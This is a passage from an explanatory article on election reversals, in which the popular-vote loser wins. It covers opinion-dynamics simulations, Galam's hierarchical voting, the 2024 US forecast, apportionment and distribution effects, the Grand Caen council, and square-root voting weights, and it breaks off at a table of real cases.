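*Block size dependence of coarse graining in discrete opinion dynamics model* (Biswas, Biswas and Sen, 2020) varies the number of blocks, this time with equal weights. The table gives the chance of a reversal in some of its simulations. In both interacting models, the noise is just above its critical value.

| People | Blocks | Random opinions | Ising | Kinetic exchange |
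|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245,025 | 9 | 19.1% | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| 245,025 | 121 | 20.4% | 14.2% | 12.1% |
| 245,025 | 1,089 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| 480,249 | 9 | 19.4% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| 480,249 | 49 | 20.4% | 17.8% | 19.2% |
| 480,249 | 1,089 | 20.4% | 10.9% | 9.1% |

When voters influence one another, the chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins falls once the blocks are smaller than the clusters of like-minded voters. Most blocks then lie inside a cluster and have similarly large majorities, so counting blocks gives nearly the same result as counting people. When opinions are random, adding blocks hardly changes the chance.

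With 1,089 blocks, roughly doubling the population also raises the chance by two or three percentage points. Biswas and colleagues conclude that on large enough grids the chance depends only on the number of blocks, but the grids in the table are clearly too small for that to hold.

The United States had 11 participating states in 1788 and has had 50 since 1959. On their curves, this whole range lies near the maximum chance of a reversal, and they suggest that splitting the larger states would sharply reduce that chance. Splitting them would help only if the electorate is near its critical point, because the random column shows no such benefit.

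They also try an extra stage, in which districts choose the winner of each block. With random opinions, this raises the chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins from about 20% to 27%. The arccosine formula gives 28.0%, because each stage multiplies the correlation with the popular vote by √(2/π), so ρ becomes 2/π. In the Ising model, the chance depends on the size of the districts. If each of 49 blocks contains 1,089 districts of nine people, it is 18.0%, almost the same as without districts, because such close neighbours mostly agree. With nine large districts per block, it is 21.8%.

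### Galam's repeated majorities

The physicist Serge Galam has long studied votes with many stages, and in these the majority usually grows. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, puts randomly chosen people into groups of three. Each group elects a representative by majority, the representatives form new groups of three, and so on up to a president. If a fraction p of the population supports A, a group elects an A supporter when all three members support A or exactly two do. The probability is:

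p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

This is below p whenever p is less than 1/2. Starting from 43%, A's share of representatives falls to about 40%, 35%, 28%, 19%, 9%, 2% and 0.2% over seven levels.

Random mixing explains the contrast with coarse graining. Every group draws on the same population, so neither side has strongholds where it wins surplus votes. In Galam's model, the bottom level is a common-leaning electorate with p fixed, so reversals matter only in a small hierarchy. With three levels and 27 people at the bottom, a candidate with 40% support has a 20% chance of winning, compared with 14.5% if the same 27 people vote directly. *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (2017) also finds that a direct vote does slightly better, because the hierarchy adds a few bottom-level patterns in which the minority wins.

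A challenger with a large majority can lose in this system because of ties. In Galam's model with groups of four, the party in power wins every two-two split, so a challenger needs more than (1 + √13)/6 of the population, about 77%, to gain support from one level to the next. In a simulation with 16,384 people, a challenger with 76.07% support lost the presidency and one with 77.05% won it.

### Are electorates near a critical point?

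Biswas and Sen model the United States crudely, as a grid of 49 blocks with equal populations but weights from 3 to 55. A voter in the heaviest block therefore has about 18 times as much weight as one in the lightest, whereas real states with more electoral votes also have more voters. Biswas and Sen report that the unequal weights considerably raise the chance of a reversal, so their model's fit to the four US cases does not come only from voters influencing one another.

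Who meets whom matters even more. When Biswas and Sen let anyone meet anyone, the clusters disappear, the relevant lead returns to a multiple of √V, and the chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins at real US margins is again negligible. Their explanation therefore works only if people influence mainly their neighbours. *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (2013) offers some support for this. It uses real population and commuting patterns to simulate people who copy others where they live and work, with some noise. The simulation reproduces the spread of vote shares across US counties from 1980 to 2012, and the slow decline in correlation between counties as distance grows.

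But voting in distant regions can be correlated without voters there influencing one another. *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (2018) describes earlier research which concluded that people copying one another could not produce the narrow, single-peaked distribution of turnout rates in the data. *The Comovement of Voter Preferences* finds that two common factors drove most of the variation in state preferences in 2024. That looks more like a national swing, which makes reversals rarer, than like clusters growing from local conversations.

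The hardest assumption to defend is that the noise is near its critical value. Biswas and Sen ran their Ising simulations 3% above the critical temperature. At that temperature, the standard solution of the model gives a correlation length, or typical cluster width, of about 19 people. In a square country of 100 million voters, each of 49 regions would be about 1,400 people wide, so the regions would be almost independent. The popular margin would typically be about 0.2 percentage points, much smaller than in most real elections. Clusters would be as wide as a region only if the temperature were within about 0.04% of critical.

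The power of 0.7 also may not apply to a real electorate. At the critical point, typical leads on a square grid grow as V to the power 0.94, while at any fixed distance above it they eventually grow as √V. The 0.7 probably reflects a transition between these two rates at the grid sizes simulated.

One argument for near-critical noise is that the distribution of real margins has a similar shape to the model's. Biswas and colleagues compared state margins in five US landslides and five close elections with simulations in which anyone can meet anyone. The landslides resembled simulations at p = 0.24, just below the critical value, and the close elections resembled those at p = 0.255, just above it. British elections showed no clear difference. The landslides include 1956, 1964 and 1972, and the close elections include 1960, 1968 and 1976, so the noise would have had to cross the critical value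 between each election and the next for twenty years. A change of candidates or economic conditions is a simpler explanation. They also divide each margin by the average, so the match is only in shape, not in size. At p = 0.24, the leading candidate in a large population would get 69% of the two-candidate vote, more than the winner got in any of the five landslides.

Close elections may also result from voters' reactions to opinion polls. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (2024) adds such a reaction to an Ising-type model. In the paper's simplest network, this reduces the swings in average opinion at low noise, without a critical point.

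### A forecast for 2024

Biswas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetic exchange opinion dynamics for the battleground-states*, used the kinetic exchange model to forecast a US presidential election. They assumed that only voters in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin could change their minds. These states had 93 electoral votes. The model gave the Democrats 226 of the remaining votes and the Republicans 219.

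The simulation had 3,421 changeable voters, one for every 10,000 registered in the seven states. At each update, a changeable voter met another changeable voter 20% of the time and a committed voter from the rest of the country 80% of the time. Once opinions settled, each state's electoral votes went to the candidate its majority favored.

In the model, the Democratic share among committed voters was 47.1%, so Republicans had a majority. The seven states followed that majority when the noise p was low, but reacted against it and leaned Democratic when p was above 1/2. Biswas, Sen and colleagues believed that hostile interactions were common, partly because the share of undecided voters was falling, and forecast a Democratic victory with a probability of at least 57%.

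The 57% figure comes from the case p = 1/2, where other people's opinions have no effect and each state is a coin toss. Seven states can vote in 128 ways. The Democrats reach 270 electoral votes in 71 of them and tie 269–269 in three. Counting half of the ties as Democratic wins gives 56.6%. The forecast therefore reflects only the Democrats' assumed head start of seven electoral votes, not how voters influence one another.

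The "at least" depends on the 47.1% figure, which was meant to reflect the 2020 results. Joe Biden won the popular vote that year by about seven million votes, and only about 0.2 million of that lead came from the seven states. In the rest of the country, the Democrats had about 53% of the two-party vote, so the model seems to have swapped the two parties' shares. With the shares corrected, hostile interactions would favour the Republicans.

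Donald Trump won all seven states and the election by 312 electoral votes to 226, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*. The other states split exactly as assumed. A single miss is weak evidence against a forecast of 57%, but a Republican sweep would have had only a 1 in 128 chance if the seven states had been independent coin tosses. Trump also won the popular vote, so the election was not a reversal.

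## How the popular margin changes the chance

With many regions of voters who choose independently, the chance of a reversal is 20.6% before the election. Once we know the popular margin, the chance ranges from 50%, if the vote was almost tied, to practically zero, if one candidate was far ahead. The 20.6% is the average of these chances over all possible margins, weighted by how often each margin occurs. The overall chance therefore depends heavily on how often the popular vote is close, as Miller points out.

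### The chance at a given margin

Suppose there are many equal, independent regions and neither candidate has a built-in advantage. Let z be the popular-vote winner's lead in votes and W the same candidate's lead in regions, each measured in its own standard deviations. The two leads have correlation ρ, the same quantity as in the arccosine formula. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) gives a convenient way to write two correlated normal quantities:

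W = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × g

Here g follows a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent of z. The first term is the lead in regions that we would expect from the lead in votes. The second is the random effect of how the votes happen to fall among the regions. A reversal occurs when W is negative, which means that g is below −ρz/√(1 − ρ²). The chance of this is:

Φ(−ρz/√(1 − ρ²))

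Φ(x) is the probability that a normal quantity like g is below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

The table shows the formula's results for regional leads that follow a bell curve, as with independent voters, and for leads that are evenly spread, as in the independent-region model. The second column gives z in percentage points for 51 regions whose vote shares have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of the national share is 10/√51, or 1.4 points. That of the popular margin is twice as large, 2.8 points, because each point above 50% adds two points to the margin.

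| z | Popular margin | Reversal, bell curve (ρ = 0.798) | Reversal, even spread (ρ = 0.866) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 points | 25% | 19% |
| 1 | 2.8 points | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 0.4% | 0.03% |

If popular margins follow a bell curve, about 94% of reversals have a margin below one standard deviation, although nearly a third of all elections have a larger margin. In the 51-region example, the chance of a reversal averages about 41% across margins below one percentage point, close to the roughly 40% that Geruso and colleagues estimate for real US elections.

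A national swing doesn't change the chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins at a given margin in percentage points. The formula therefore still works, as long as z is the margin divided by the standard deviation that regional differences alone would produce.

### Why a nearly tied vote is a coin toss

If every vote in a nearly tied election switched to the other candidate, the popular vote would still be nearly tied, but the other candidate would win most regions. In a model that treats the candidates alike, these two elections are equally likely, so each candidate wins most regions in half of all nearly tied elections. The few votes that put one candidate ahead nationally are unlikely to change who wins any region, so they give that candidate almost no advantage in winning most regions.

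A candidate with 50.01% of the vote therefore has nearly the same chance of winning as one with 49.99%. The chance doesn't jump when a candidate reaches a majority, as a VoxEU article on US elections points out.

If one party's votes are better distributed across regions, a tied popular vote no longer gives each party an even chance of winning. Geruso and colleagues estimate that modern Republicans would win about 65% of the elections in which they narrowly lose the popular vote. They would then lose about 35% of those in which they narrowly win it. If each party is equally likely to be just ahead, the candidate with fewer votes still wins half of all nearly tied elections.

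### A model with a favourite

We rarely know the margin in advance, but we often know who is likely to win, so Feix and colleagues add a favourite to the independent-region model. They could not use a model in which voters are independent, because even a slight preference for one candidate would then decide every large region, and reversals would disappear.

The same is true of many voting rules without winner-take-all regions. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) cites a theorem by Kalai about independent voters who each have the same probability, above one half, of voting for a particular candidate. That candidate is almost certain to win under any rule that treats the candidates alike, never penalises a candidate for gaining a vote, and gives each voter only a tiny chance of being decisive.

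When votes are correlated, a large electorate doesn't guarantee that the favourite wins. In one of the paper's examples, all voters have the same probability of choosing the favourite, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 100%. A typical voter is therefore 55% likely to choose the favourite, but the favourite wins only about 56% of the time, however many people vote.

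In Feix and colleagues' model, each region's support for the favourite is equally likely to be anything from 50% + E − D to 50% + E + D, where E is the favourite's expected advantage and D is half the width of the range. Doubling both E and D doubles every region's distance from 50%, which changes neither the regional winners nor the popular-vote winner. The chance of a reversal therefore depends only on p = E/D, the expected advantage relative to the variation between regions. For example, the chance is the same when the favourite's expected support is 51% and regions range from 46% to 56% as when it is 55% and regions range from 30% to 80%.

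### Three regions and a slight favourite

With three large regions, the chance of a reversal is:

- (1 + 3p² − 8p³)/8 when p is between 0 and 1/3
- (1 + 9p − 21p² + 11p³)/16 when p is between 1/3 and 1

The chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins rises from 12.5% without a favourite to 13.3% at p = 1/4, then falls to 10.2% at p = 1/2 and to zero at p = 1. At p = 1, the favourite has at least 50% support in every region and so carries all three.

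The chance of a reversal rises at first because a larger advantage makes one kind of reversal more likely by more than it makes the other less likely. The favourite wins two regions with fewer votes overall with probability (1 − p)³/16, and wins the popular vote but loses two regions with probability ((1 + p)³ − 16p³)/16 when p is at most 1/3. Both probabilities are 6.25% when p is zero. At p = 1/4, the first has fallen to 2.6% and the second has risen to 10.6%.

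A slight advantage helps the favourite win one region by more and lose the other two by less, so the favourite more often wins the popular vote despite losing two regions. A larger advantage makes the favourite less likely to lose two regions. The formula changes at p = 1/3 because the favourite's largest possible lead in one region then equals the opponent's largest possible leads in the other two combined.

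### Fifty-one regions

In Feix and colleagues' simulations with 51 regions, reversals occur in about 7% of elections at p = 0.2 and about 1.5% at p = 0.3. Above p = 0.3, they practically disappear. The table lists some vote shares that produce these values of p.

| Favourite's expected popular vote | Range of regional support, 7% chance | Range of regional support, 1.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46% to 56% | 47.7% to 54.3% |
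| 52% | 42% to 62% | 45.3% to 58.7% |
| 53% | 38% to 68% | 43% to 63% |
| 55% | 30% to 80% | 38.3% to 71.7% |

If D is 10 points, raising the favourite's expected vote from 52% to 53% cuts the chance of a reversal from 7% to 1.5%. Real regions may vary more than this. In Feix and colleagues' tally of the 2000 US election, the Democratic share had a standard deviation of about 9 points across states. An even spread with the same standard deviation has a D of about 15.5 points. The favourite would then need an expected 53% of the vote to bring the chance of a reversal down to 7%, and almost 55% to bring it down to 1.5%.

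We can check the simulations by looking at single regions. The favourite carries each region with probability (1 + p)/2, which is 60% at p = 0.2. With 51 independent regions, the favourite fails to carry a majority of them 7.4% of the time. In most of these elections the favourite still wins the popular vote, so about 6.7% of all elections are reversals. At p = 0.3, the same calculation gives 1.4%. Almost all of these reversals go against the favourite, since the favourite loses the popular vote in fewer than 1% of elections at either value.

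These figures assume that we know the size of the advantage exactly. A forecaster who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 should average the chances for the two values, about 15% and 1.4%. That gives roughly 8%, a little more than the chance at p = 0.2. Uncertainty matters more when one candidate is a strong favourite, because a reversal is then likely only if the forecast is wrong.

### The maximum-entropy version

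Feix and colleagues first tried another way of adding a favourite. They wanted to assume nothing about the regions except the size of the favourite's advantage, so they fixed the average support across regions and chose the distribution with that average that had the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

The resulting density at a support level y is proportional to e to the power −λy, where λ depends on the average support. When the average is 50%, λ is zero and the model reduces to the independent-region model. When the average is 55%, λ is −0.604, and the density rises from 0.73 at zero support to 1.33 at full support.

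Feix and colleagues judged this unrealistic because it leaves too many regions almost unanimous. When the favourite averages 55%, the opponent gets more than 75% of the vote in about a fifth of regions, and the favourite does so in nearly a third. The state results they tallied for 2000 were far less lopsided. Because regional support varied so widely, the chance of a reversal fell only slowly as they added regions, even with what they considered a strong favourite.

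Under the tilted density, the favourite's median regional share is 57.4% and the mean is 55%, so the favourite's votes are better placed as well as more numerous. Moving an even spread up by E instead keeps the mean and median equal, which makes it easier to see the effect of the popular advantage alone.

### When more regions protect the majority

The next table shows how the number of regions affects the chance of a reversal in the model with a favourite. The figures for 51 and 651 regions with a favourite are approximate.

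| Equal regions | No favourite | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 51 | 16.4% | 15% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 651 | 16.6% | 0.5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A favourite's expected lead in regions is p times the number of regions, N, but the standard deviation of that lead grows only in proportion to √N. At p = 0.2, the expected lead with 51 regions is about 10, with a standard deviation of 7. With 651 regions, the expected lead is about 130, with a standard deviation of 25, so the favourite almost always wins a majority of regions.

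In an even contest, the popular-vote winner leads only by chance. As regions are added, that lead grows no faster than the mismatch between votes and regions, and it shrinks as a percentage of the vote. But more regions protect a winner whose margin stays the same in percentage points. If regional shares follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a two-point margin gives a 17% chance of a reversal with 51 regions but only about 0.04% with 651.

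Böttcher and Kernell find the same contrast with independent voters. If each voter is more than 50% likely to choose A, a two-stage vote elects A more often as the number of regions grows, provided the regions stay the same size, but still less often than a direct vote would. If each voter is exactly 50% likely to choose A, both methods elect A half the time, however many regions there are. But they don't always pick the same winner in a given election, so reversals can persist.

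The protection depends on regions varying independently. Häggström and colleagues prove that correlated votes can make a favourite certain to lose under any rule that treats all voters alike, except simple majority. In the nine-voter example, D wins all three votes in one region and one vote in each of the other two. If we choose at random which region is unanimous and which voter chooses D in each of the others, every voter has a 5/9 chance of choosing D, but D always loses two regions to one.

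## Unequal regions and unequal weights

When regions differ in size, a reversal still depends on a mean and a median, but the two are weighted differently. A candidate's share of the popular vote is the mean of their regional shares, weighted by the votes cast in each region. To find the median, we list the regions from the candidate's weakest to strongest and add up their voting weights until the sum passes half of the total. The candidate wins if their share in the region where this happens is above one half. A reversal occurs when one half lies between the mean and the median.

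### The council of Grand Caen

Feix and colleagues found an example in Grand Caen, a group of 18 French towns with a joint council of 70 seats. Each town's seats go to whichever side wins that town's election. In 2001 the left received 54.3% of the vote and the right 44.3%, but the left won only 26 of the 70 seats.

The city of Caen had 26 seats, and the right won there by 20,065 votes to 14,575. The left won 11 of the 18 towns, but those 11 had only two or three seats each. In Hérouville, two left-wing lists split the vote and the right took all seven seats with 44.2%. A united left would have won those seats, but would still have lost the council by 37 seats to 33.

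Excluding other votes, the left's mean share was 55.1%. Caen cast 54% of the remaining votes but had 37% of the seats. If seats had been proportional to votes, Caen alone would have decided the council, and the left's median share would have been the 42.1% it won in Caen. With the actual seats, the median fell between the left's 43.2% in Carpiquet and its 48.2% in Bretteville. Caen's shortage of seats therefore helped the left, but not enough to change the result.

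The left's popular majority is less certain than it looks, because the right had no candidates in eight of the towns. The left received about 11,000 votes there, nearly a third of its total, and led by only about 6,500 votes overall. If right-wing candidates had stood and taken 30% of those 11,000 votes, the left's lead would have disappeared.

Lahrach and Merlin searched more systematically, using elections to French departmental councils from 1985 to 2004. They identified the departments where reversals occurred and compared their frequency with that predicted by the theoretical models. Each canton, or district, elected one councillor whatever its population, so small cantons had more weight than their votes would justify. *Which voting rule minimizes the probability of the referendum paradox?* uses French data to examine how many seats each district should have and how large a majority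 a council should require.

### Apportionment and distribution effects

Miller divides the causes of bias into apportionment effects and distribution effects. Apportionment effects arise when the regions' weights do not match the votes cast in them, as with Caen's shortage of seats. Distribution effects arise when one candidate's votes are spread more efficiently than the other's, which is the only cause of bias in the nine-voter example.

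In US presidential elections, each state has two electoral votes for its senators, plus one for each of its seats in the House of Representatives, which depend on population. Even the smallest state therefore has three. House seats come in whole numbers and are based on census figures that can be up to ten years old and that include people who cannot vote. In 1916 Illinois had 29 electoral votes and New York had 45, but Illinois cast more popular votes because women could vote for president there.

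Such mismatches create a bias only if one candidate does better in the states that gain from them. To find the largest possible bias, Miller ranks the states by how far their weight exceeds their share of the votes. In recent elections, the states at the top of this list could hold a majority of electoral votes with only about 45% of the popular vote. A candidate who barely won those states and received no votes elsewhere would win with about 22.5% of the popular vote, instead of the 25% needed when weights match votes.

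To separate the two effects, Miller recalculates each election with electoral votes exactly proportional to the votes cast in each state, using fractions where necessary. This is "perfect apportionment". Any bias that remains is a distribution effect, and the rest of the original bias is an apportionment effect. In 1988, for example, the Democrats needed 50.08% of the popular vote under the actual weights and 50.05% under perfect apportionment. Distribution therefore cost them 0.05 points and apportionment 0.03. (The formula in Miller's 2011 paper has a sign error, which turns the apportionment effect into an advantage of 0.13 points for the Democrats.)

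Alan Natapoff proposed in 1996 that the United States adopt perfect apportionment. Voters who expected their candidate to lose their state could then help by staying home, because lower turnout would reduce the state's weight. Natapoff saw this as an advantage, since it would give candidates a reason to win over their opponents' supporters in safe states.

Perfect apportionment would have made Gore president in 2000. Bush carried states with 271 of the 538 electoral votes, but those states cast only 48.9% of the popular vote. It would also have created a reversal in 1916, when Woodrow Wilson beat Charles Evans Hughes in both popular and electoral votes. With weights that matched the votes cast, Hughes would have won. The total number of reversals would therefore have stayed the same. (Miller's 2011 paper also lists 1876 as corrected, but Miller's 2021 update does not.)

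### The size of the House

The two electoral votes that each state has for its senators partly explain the 2000 and 1916 results. Bush won 30 states in 2000, so without these votes he loses 60 electoral votes, while Gore loses 42, including two for the District of Columbia. Gore then wins by 225 to 211. In 1916 Wilson also won 30 states and Hughes only 18, so the same change makes Hughes the winner by 219 to 216.

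Enlarging the House has a similar effect, because the electoral votes based on Senate seats become a smaller part of the total and rounding matters less. The number of House seats has been fixed at 435 since 1911, apart from a temporary increase, but Congress can change it by law. Barthélémy, Martin and Piggins (2011), in *U.S. Presidential Elections and the Referendum Paradox*, describe work by Neubauer and Zeitlin on how the size of the House would have affected the 2000 election. Bush wins with any House of fewer than 491 seats, and Gore wins with any House of more than 597, except for a tie at 655. Between those sizes, the winner changes back and forth, because each added seat gives an electoral vote to whichever candidate carried the state that receives it.

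In 1941 there was one representative for every 301,000 people. Keeping that ratio would have required 830 seats by the 1990 census. With that many seats, Gore would have won the 2000 election by 471 electoral votes to 463.

The method used to round each state's number of House seats can also change who wins. Thomas Jefferson's method divides each state's population by a common number and always rounds down, which favours large states. After the 2000 census it would have given California 55 House seats, compared with 50 under John Quincy Adams's method, which always rounds up. Barthélémy and colleagues find that Gore would have won in 2000 if Congress had used Jefferson's method, but not under any of the other five methods they tested. In 1876, when Rutherford Hayes beat Samuel Tilden by one electoral vote, Tilden would have won under either of two standard methods.

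No size of House prevents reversals in every election. A large enough House would have created one in 1916, and a smaller House would have created one in 1976, when Gerald Ford carried more states than Jimmy Carter but lost. In 1888 the candidate with fewer votes would have won under every variation that Barthélémy and colleagues tried. *Trump’s victory like Harrison, not Hayes and Bush* (Barthélémy, Martin and Piggins, 2017) compares the 2016 election to that of 1888. Without the electoral votes based on Senate seats, and with every state's electors voting as a bloc, Trump would still have won by 245 to 191.

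### How the two effects have offset each other

Apportionment and distribution effects have usually favoured opposite parties in US presidential elections. In Miller's two-candidate version of the 1860 election, Lincoln's states cast 67% of the popular vote but had 56% of the electoral votes. His votes were distributed well enough to outweigh this disadvantage. The South had extra weight because three fifths of its slaves counted towards its House seats, and because its states were smaller on average, allowed fewer free men to vote and had lower turnout.

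A milder version of this pattern lasted into the twentieth century. Democrats won the South by very large margins, which wasted many of their votes, but turnout there was so low that each vote carried extra weight. By Miller's estimates, distribution effects favoured the Republicans in every election from 1876 to 1956, and apportionment effects favoured the Democrats in every election from 1904 to 1956. Perfect apportionment would have removed the Democrats' offsetting advantage, so it would have increased the average bias over the whole period.

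After 1964, the apportionment and distribution effects both became small, as the South moved towards the Republicans and the Voting Rights Act raised turnout there. Apportionment effects have not favoured the Democrats since 1956, while distribution effects mostly gave them a modest advantage until 2012.

In 2016 and 2020, distribution effects strongly favoured the Republicans. If each state had split its electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote in 2016, only apportionment effects would have remained, and Clinton would have needed about 50.5% of the two-party vote to win instead of the 51.5% she actually needed. Distribution effects therefore account for roughly two thirds of her disadvantage.

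### Three unequal regions

Unequal sizes also change the chance of a reversal when neither candidate has a lasting advantage. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2003), in *Fair and Efficient Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union*, derived exact formulas for three large regions with one vote each. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the regions' shares of the population, from largest to smallest. For independent voters, the chance of a reversal is:

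(arccos√m₁ + arccos√m₂ + arccos√m₃)/π − 3/4

This follows from the same counting argument as for equal regions. Each region's share of the variance in the national lead equals its share of the population, mᵢ, so the correlation between its lead and the national lead is √mᵢ instead of √(1/3).

For independent regions, as long as none has more than half the population, the chance is:

(m₁³ + m₂³ + m₃³ − (m₁ − m₂)³ − (m₁ − m₃)³ − (m₂ − m₃)³) / (24m₁m₂m₃)

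| Population shares | Independent voters | Independent regions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 16.4% | 14.0% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 19.4% | 22.6% |

The chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins rises towards 25% as the smallest region shrinks. The two large regions disagree half of the time, and the small one then decides the election. It has too few voters to affect the popular vote much, so the candidate who wins it has fewer votes overall in about half of these cases.

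Weighting three regions by population doesn't change who wins as long as none has more than half the weight, because any two can still outvote the third. In the independent-region model, the chance of a reversal increases as the regions become more unequal, until one has more than half the weight.

Inequality has a stronger effect in this model because a region's typical lead is proportional to its population rather than to its square root. A region's lead in votes is its population multiplied by its percentage margin, so a wider range of support has the same effect as a larger population. Doubling one region's range earlier therefore gave the same 16.7% as the 50–25–25 split here.

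A region with more than half of the weight decides the election alone. A reversal then happens when the losing candidate's combined margin in the other regions exceeds the winner's margin in the dominant region. If voters choose independently, the chance of this is arccos(√m₁)/π, where m₁ is the dominant region's share of the population. The chance is 25% when that share is just over half, 14.8% when it is 80% and 10.2% when it is 90%. Reversals become rarer as the dominant region grows because it also has more influence on the popular vote.

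With independent voters and weights proportional to population, the chance of a reversal jumps from 16.7% to 25% as the largest region in the 50–25–25 split grows past one half. It does not jump in the independent-region model. In that model, when one region is exactly as large as the other two combined and votes against both, its lead is equally likely to be larger or smaller than their combined lead. The chance of a reversal is therefore the same whether the large region or the other two win.

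### Which weights are best

The best weights depend on whether we want to make reversals rare or to keep the defeated majority small. Suppose we know who carried each region but not by how much. To minimise the mean majority deficit, we should elect the candidate with the higher expected total vote, which we find by adding up the expected margins in the regions each candidate carried. If the regions are independent and neither candidate is the favourite, each region's weight should therefore be its expected margin.

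If voters choose independently, the expected margin in a region of n voters is about √(2n/π), so a region with four times as many voters should have only twice the weight. Lionel Penrose proposed this square-root rule in 1946, and Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover later justified it with the majority deficit.

To minimise the chance of a reversal, a rule must instead elect whichever candidate is more likely to have won the popular vote, who is not always the candidate with the higher expected total. Suppose three regions have 69%, 15.5% and 15.5% of the population. The square roots of these shares are 0.83, 0.39 and 0.39, so the square-root rule lets the largest region decide alone. The table compares this rule with giving each region one vote, for 100 million independent voters.

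| | Square-root weights | One vote each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reversal | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| Average lead reversed | 3,600 votes | 4,200 votes |
| Mean majority deficit | 680 votes | 760 votes |

The two rules give different results only when the largest region votes against both of the others. In these cases, the largest region's expected margin is larger than the other two regions' combined, but a few very large margins raise that average. The two smaller regions have the larger combined margin 51.5% of the time, so letting them win makes reversals slightly rarer, but the reversals that remain are larger on average.

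Feix and colleagues conjectured in 2003 that the square-root rule always minimises the chance of a reversal for independent voters. *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* (Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues, 2014) showed that it fails to do so in some federations of three regions. By the formulas above, if the two smaller regions are equal in size, the rule fails when the largest has between 66.7% and 70.7% of the population. In that range, the square-root rule lets the largest region decide alone, but giving each region one vote produces fewer reversals.

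The failure is small, and it depends on there being few regions. With many regions, none of them dominant, the combined margins nearly follow a bell curve, so the candidate with the higher expected total is also the more likely popular-vote winner. We can then use the arccosine formula again, with a more general correlation:

ρ = Σwᵢ·E|Mᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ² × Σσᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is region i's weight, E|Mᵢ| is its expected margin and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its lead. The correlation is highest when each weight is proportional to its region's expected margin. With these weights, the chance of a reversal is the same as for equal regions, however unequal the populations are. The next table gives the results when half the regions have four times as many voters as the other half.

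| Weights | Independent voters | Independent regions |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 22.7% | 23.4% |
| Square root of population | 20.6% | 17.9% |
| Proportional to population | 21.6% | 16.7% |

Miller's early simulations of the Electoral College with coin-tossing voters gave the candidate with fewer votes a somewhat greater than 20.5% chance of winning, and it was unclear whether unequal states or imperfect apportionment was responsible for the excess. The table suggests that unequal states are enough to produce it. If voters are independent, even weights exactly proportional to population are too high for large states.

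With few regions, many different sets of weights produce the same rule, because weights matter only in determining which groups of regions can win. Feix and colleagues simulated elections in five independent regions with populations in the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 1.8 : 2.3 : 3.2, and set each region's weight to its population raised to some power. Varying the power produced only six different rules. Giving each region one vote produced a reversal in about 19% of elections, and letting the largest region decide alone produced one in about 24%. Powers between 0.9 and 1.3, including proportional weights (a power of 1), gave the lowest rate, about 16%.

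### Why correlation favours proportional weights

The square-root rule depends on voters being independent. Kirsch and Langner, in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, consider regions that are independent of each other but whose voters share a local bias. In a large region, the expected margin is then proportional to the number of voters, so the best weights are too. Like Kirsch and Toth, they minimise the average squared gap instead of the majority deficit, but under both measures the best weight is the expected margin.

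Even a very small shared bias makes the best weights nearly proportional. Suppose the bias moves a region's vote share with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. In a region of a million voters, random variation between individuals adds only a twentieth of a point. The best weights for regions of this size or larger are then within about half a percent of being proportional. The square-root rule would be a good approximation only for regions with far fewer than 10,000 voters.

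The best weights depend on how strongly voters influence one another. In the Curie–Weiss model, a region's best weight grows as the square root of its population if the influence is weak, as population to the power 3/4 at the critical strength, and in proportion to population if the influence is stronger.

Penrose's second argument for square-root weights was based on the power of individual voters. If voters are independent, the chance that one person decides the result in a region of n voters is proportional to 1/√n. Weights proportional to √n appear to cancel this difference between regions. *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* (Grimmett, 2018) explains how the two arguments are related. The expected margin equals n times each voter's "conditional influence", which is how much more likely a candidate is to win given that this voter supports them.

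Conditional influence equals the chance of being decisive when voters are independent, but it can be far larger when their votes are correlated, because one person's vote is then also evidence of how others are voting. In the independent-region model, a voter in a region of n voters is decisive with probability only 1/n, but conditional influence is about 1/2 regardless of the region's size. The expected margin is therefore about n/2, and the best weights are again proportional to n.

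If the whole federation shares one bias, all large regions nearly always vote the same way. Kirsch and Langner show that any set of weights is then close to the best possible.

The choice has practical consequences in the European Union's Council of Ministers. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* finds that the voting weights in the Treaty of Nice grew roughly as population to the power 0.48, close to a square root. Members could still invoke these rules until 2017, when the Treaty of Lisbon's more proportional system fully replaced them. Some mathematicians have campaigned for exact square-root weights, under which Germany, with 189 times Malta's population, would have about 14 times its weight.

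Grimmett considers the assumptions behind that proposal unrealistic, partly because some measures are systematically more popular in some countries than in others. Election data are also evidence against it, since percentage margins do not shrink as quickly in larger electorates as the square-root rule requires. But Grimmett offers no better set of weights, and argues that choosing weights requires political judgement as well as mathematics.

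## How often real elections are reversed

Four US presidential elections since 1828 have been reversals, and the party with fewer votes has also won more seats in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The table lists the best-known cases, with popular-vote margins based on the two-party vote.

| Election | More votes (millions) | More seats or electoral votes (millions of votes) | Popular margin | Seats or electoral votes |
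|---|---|---|---|---|
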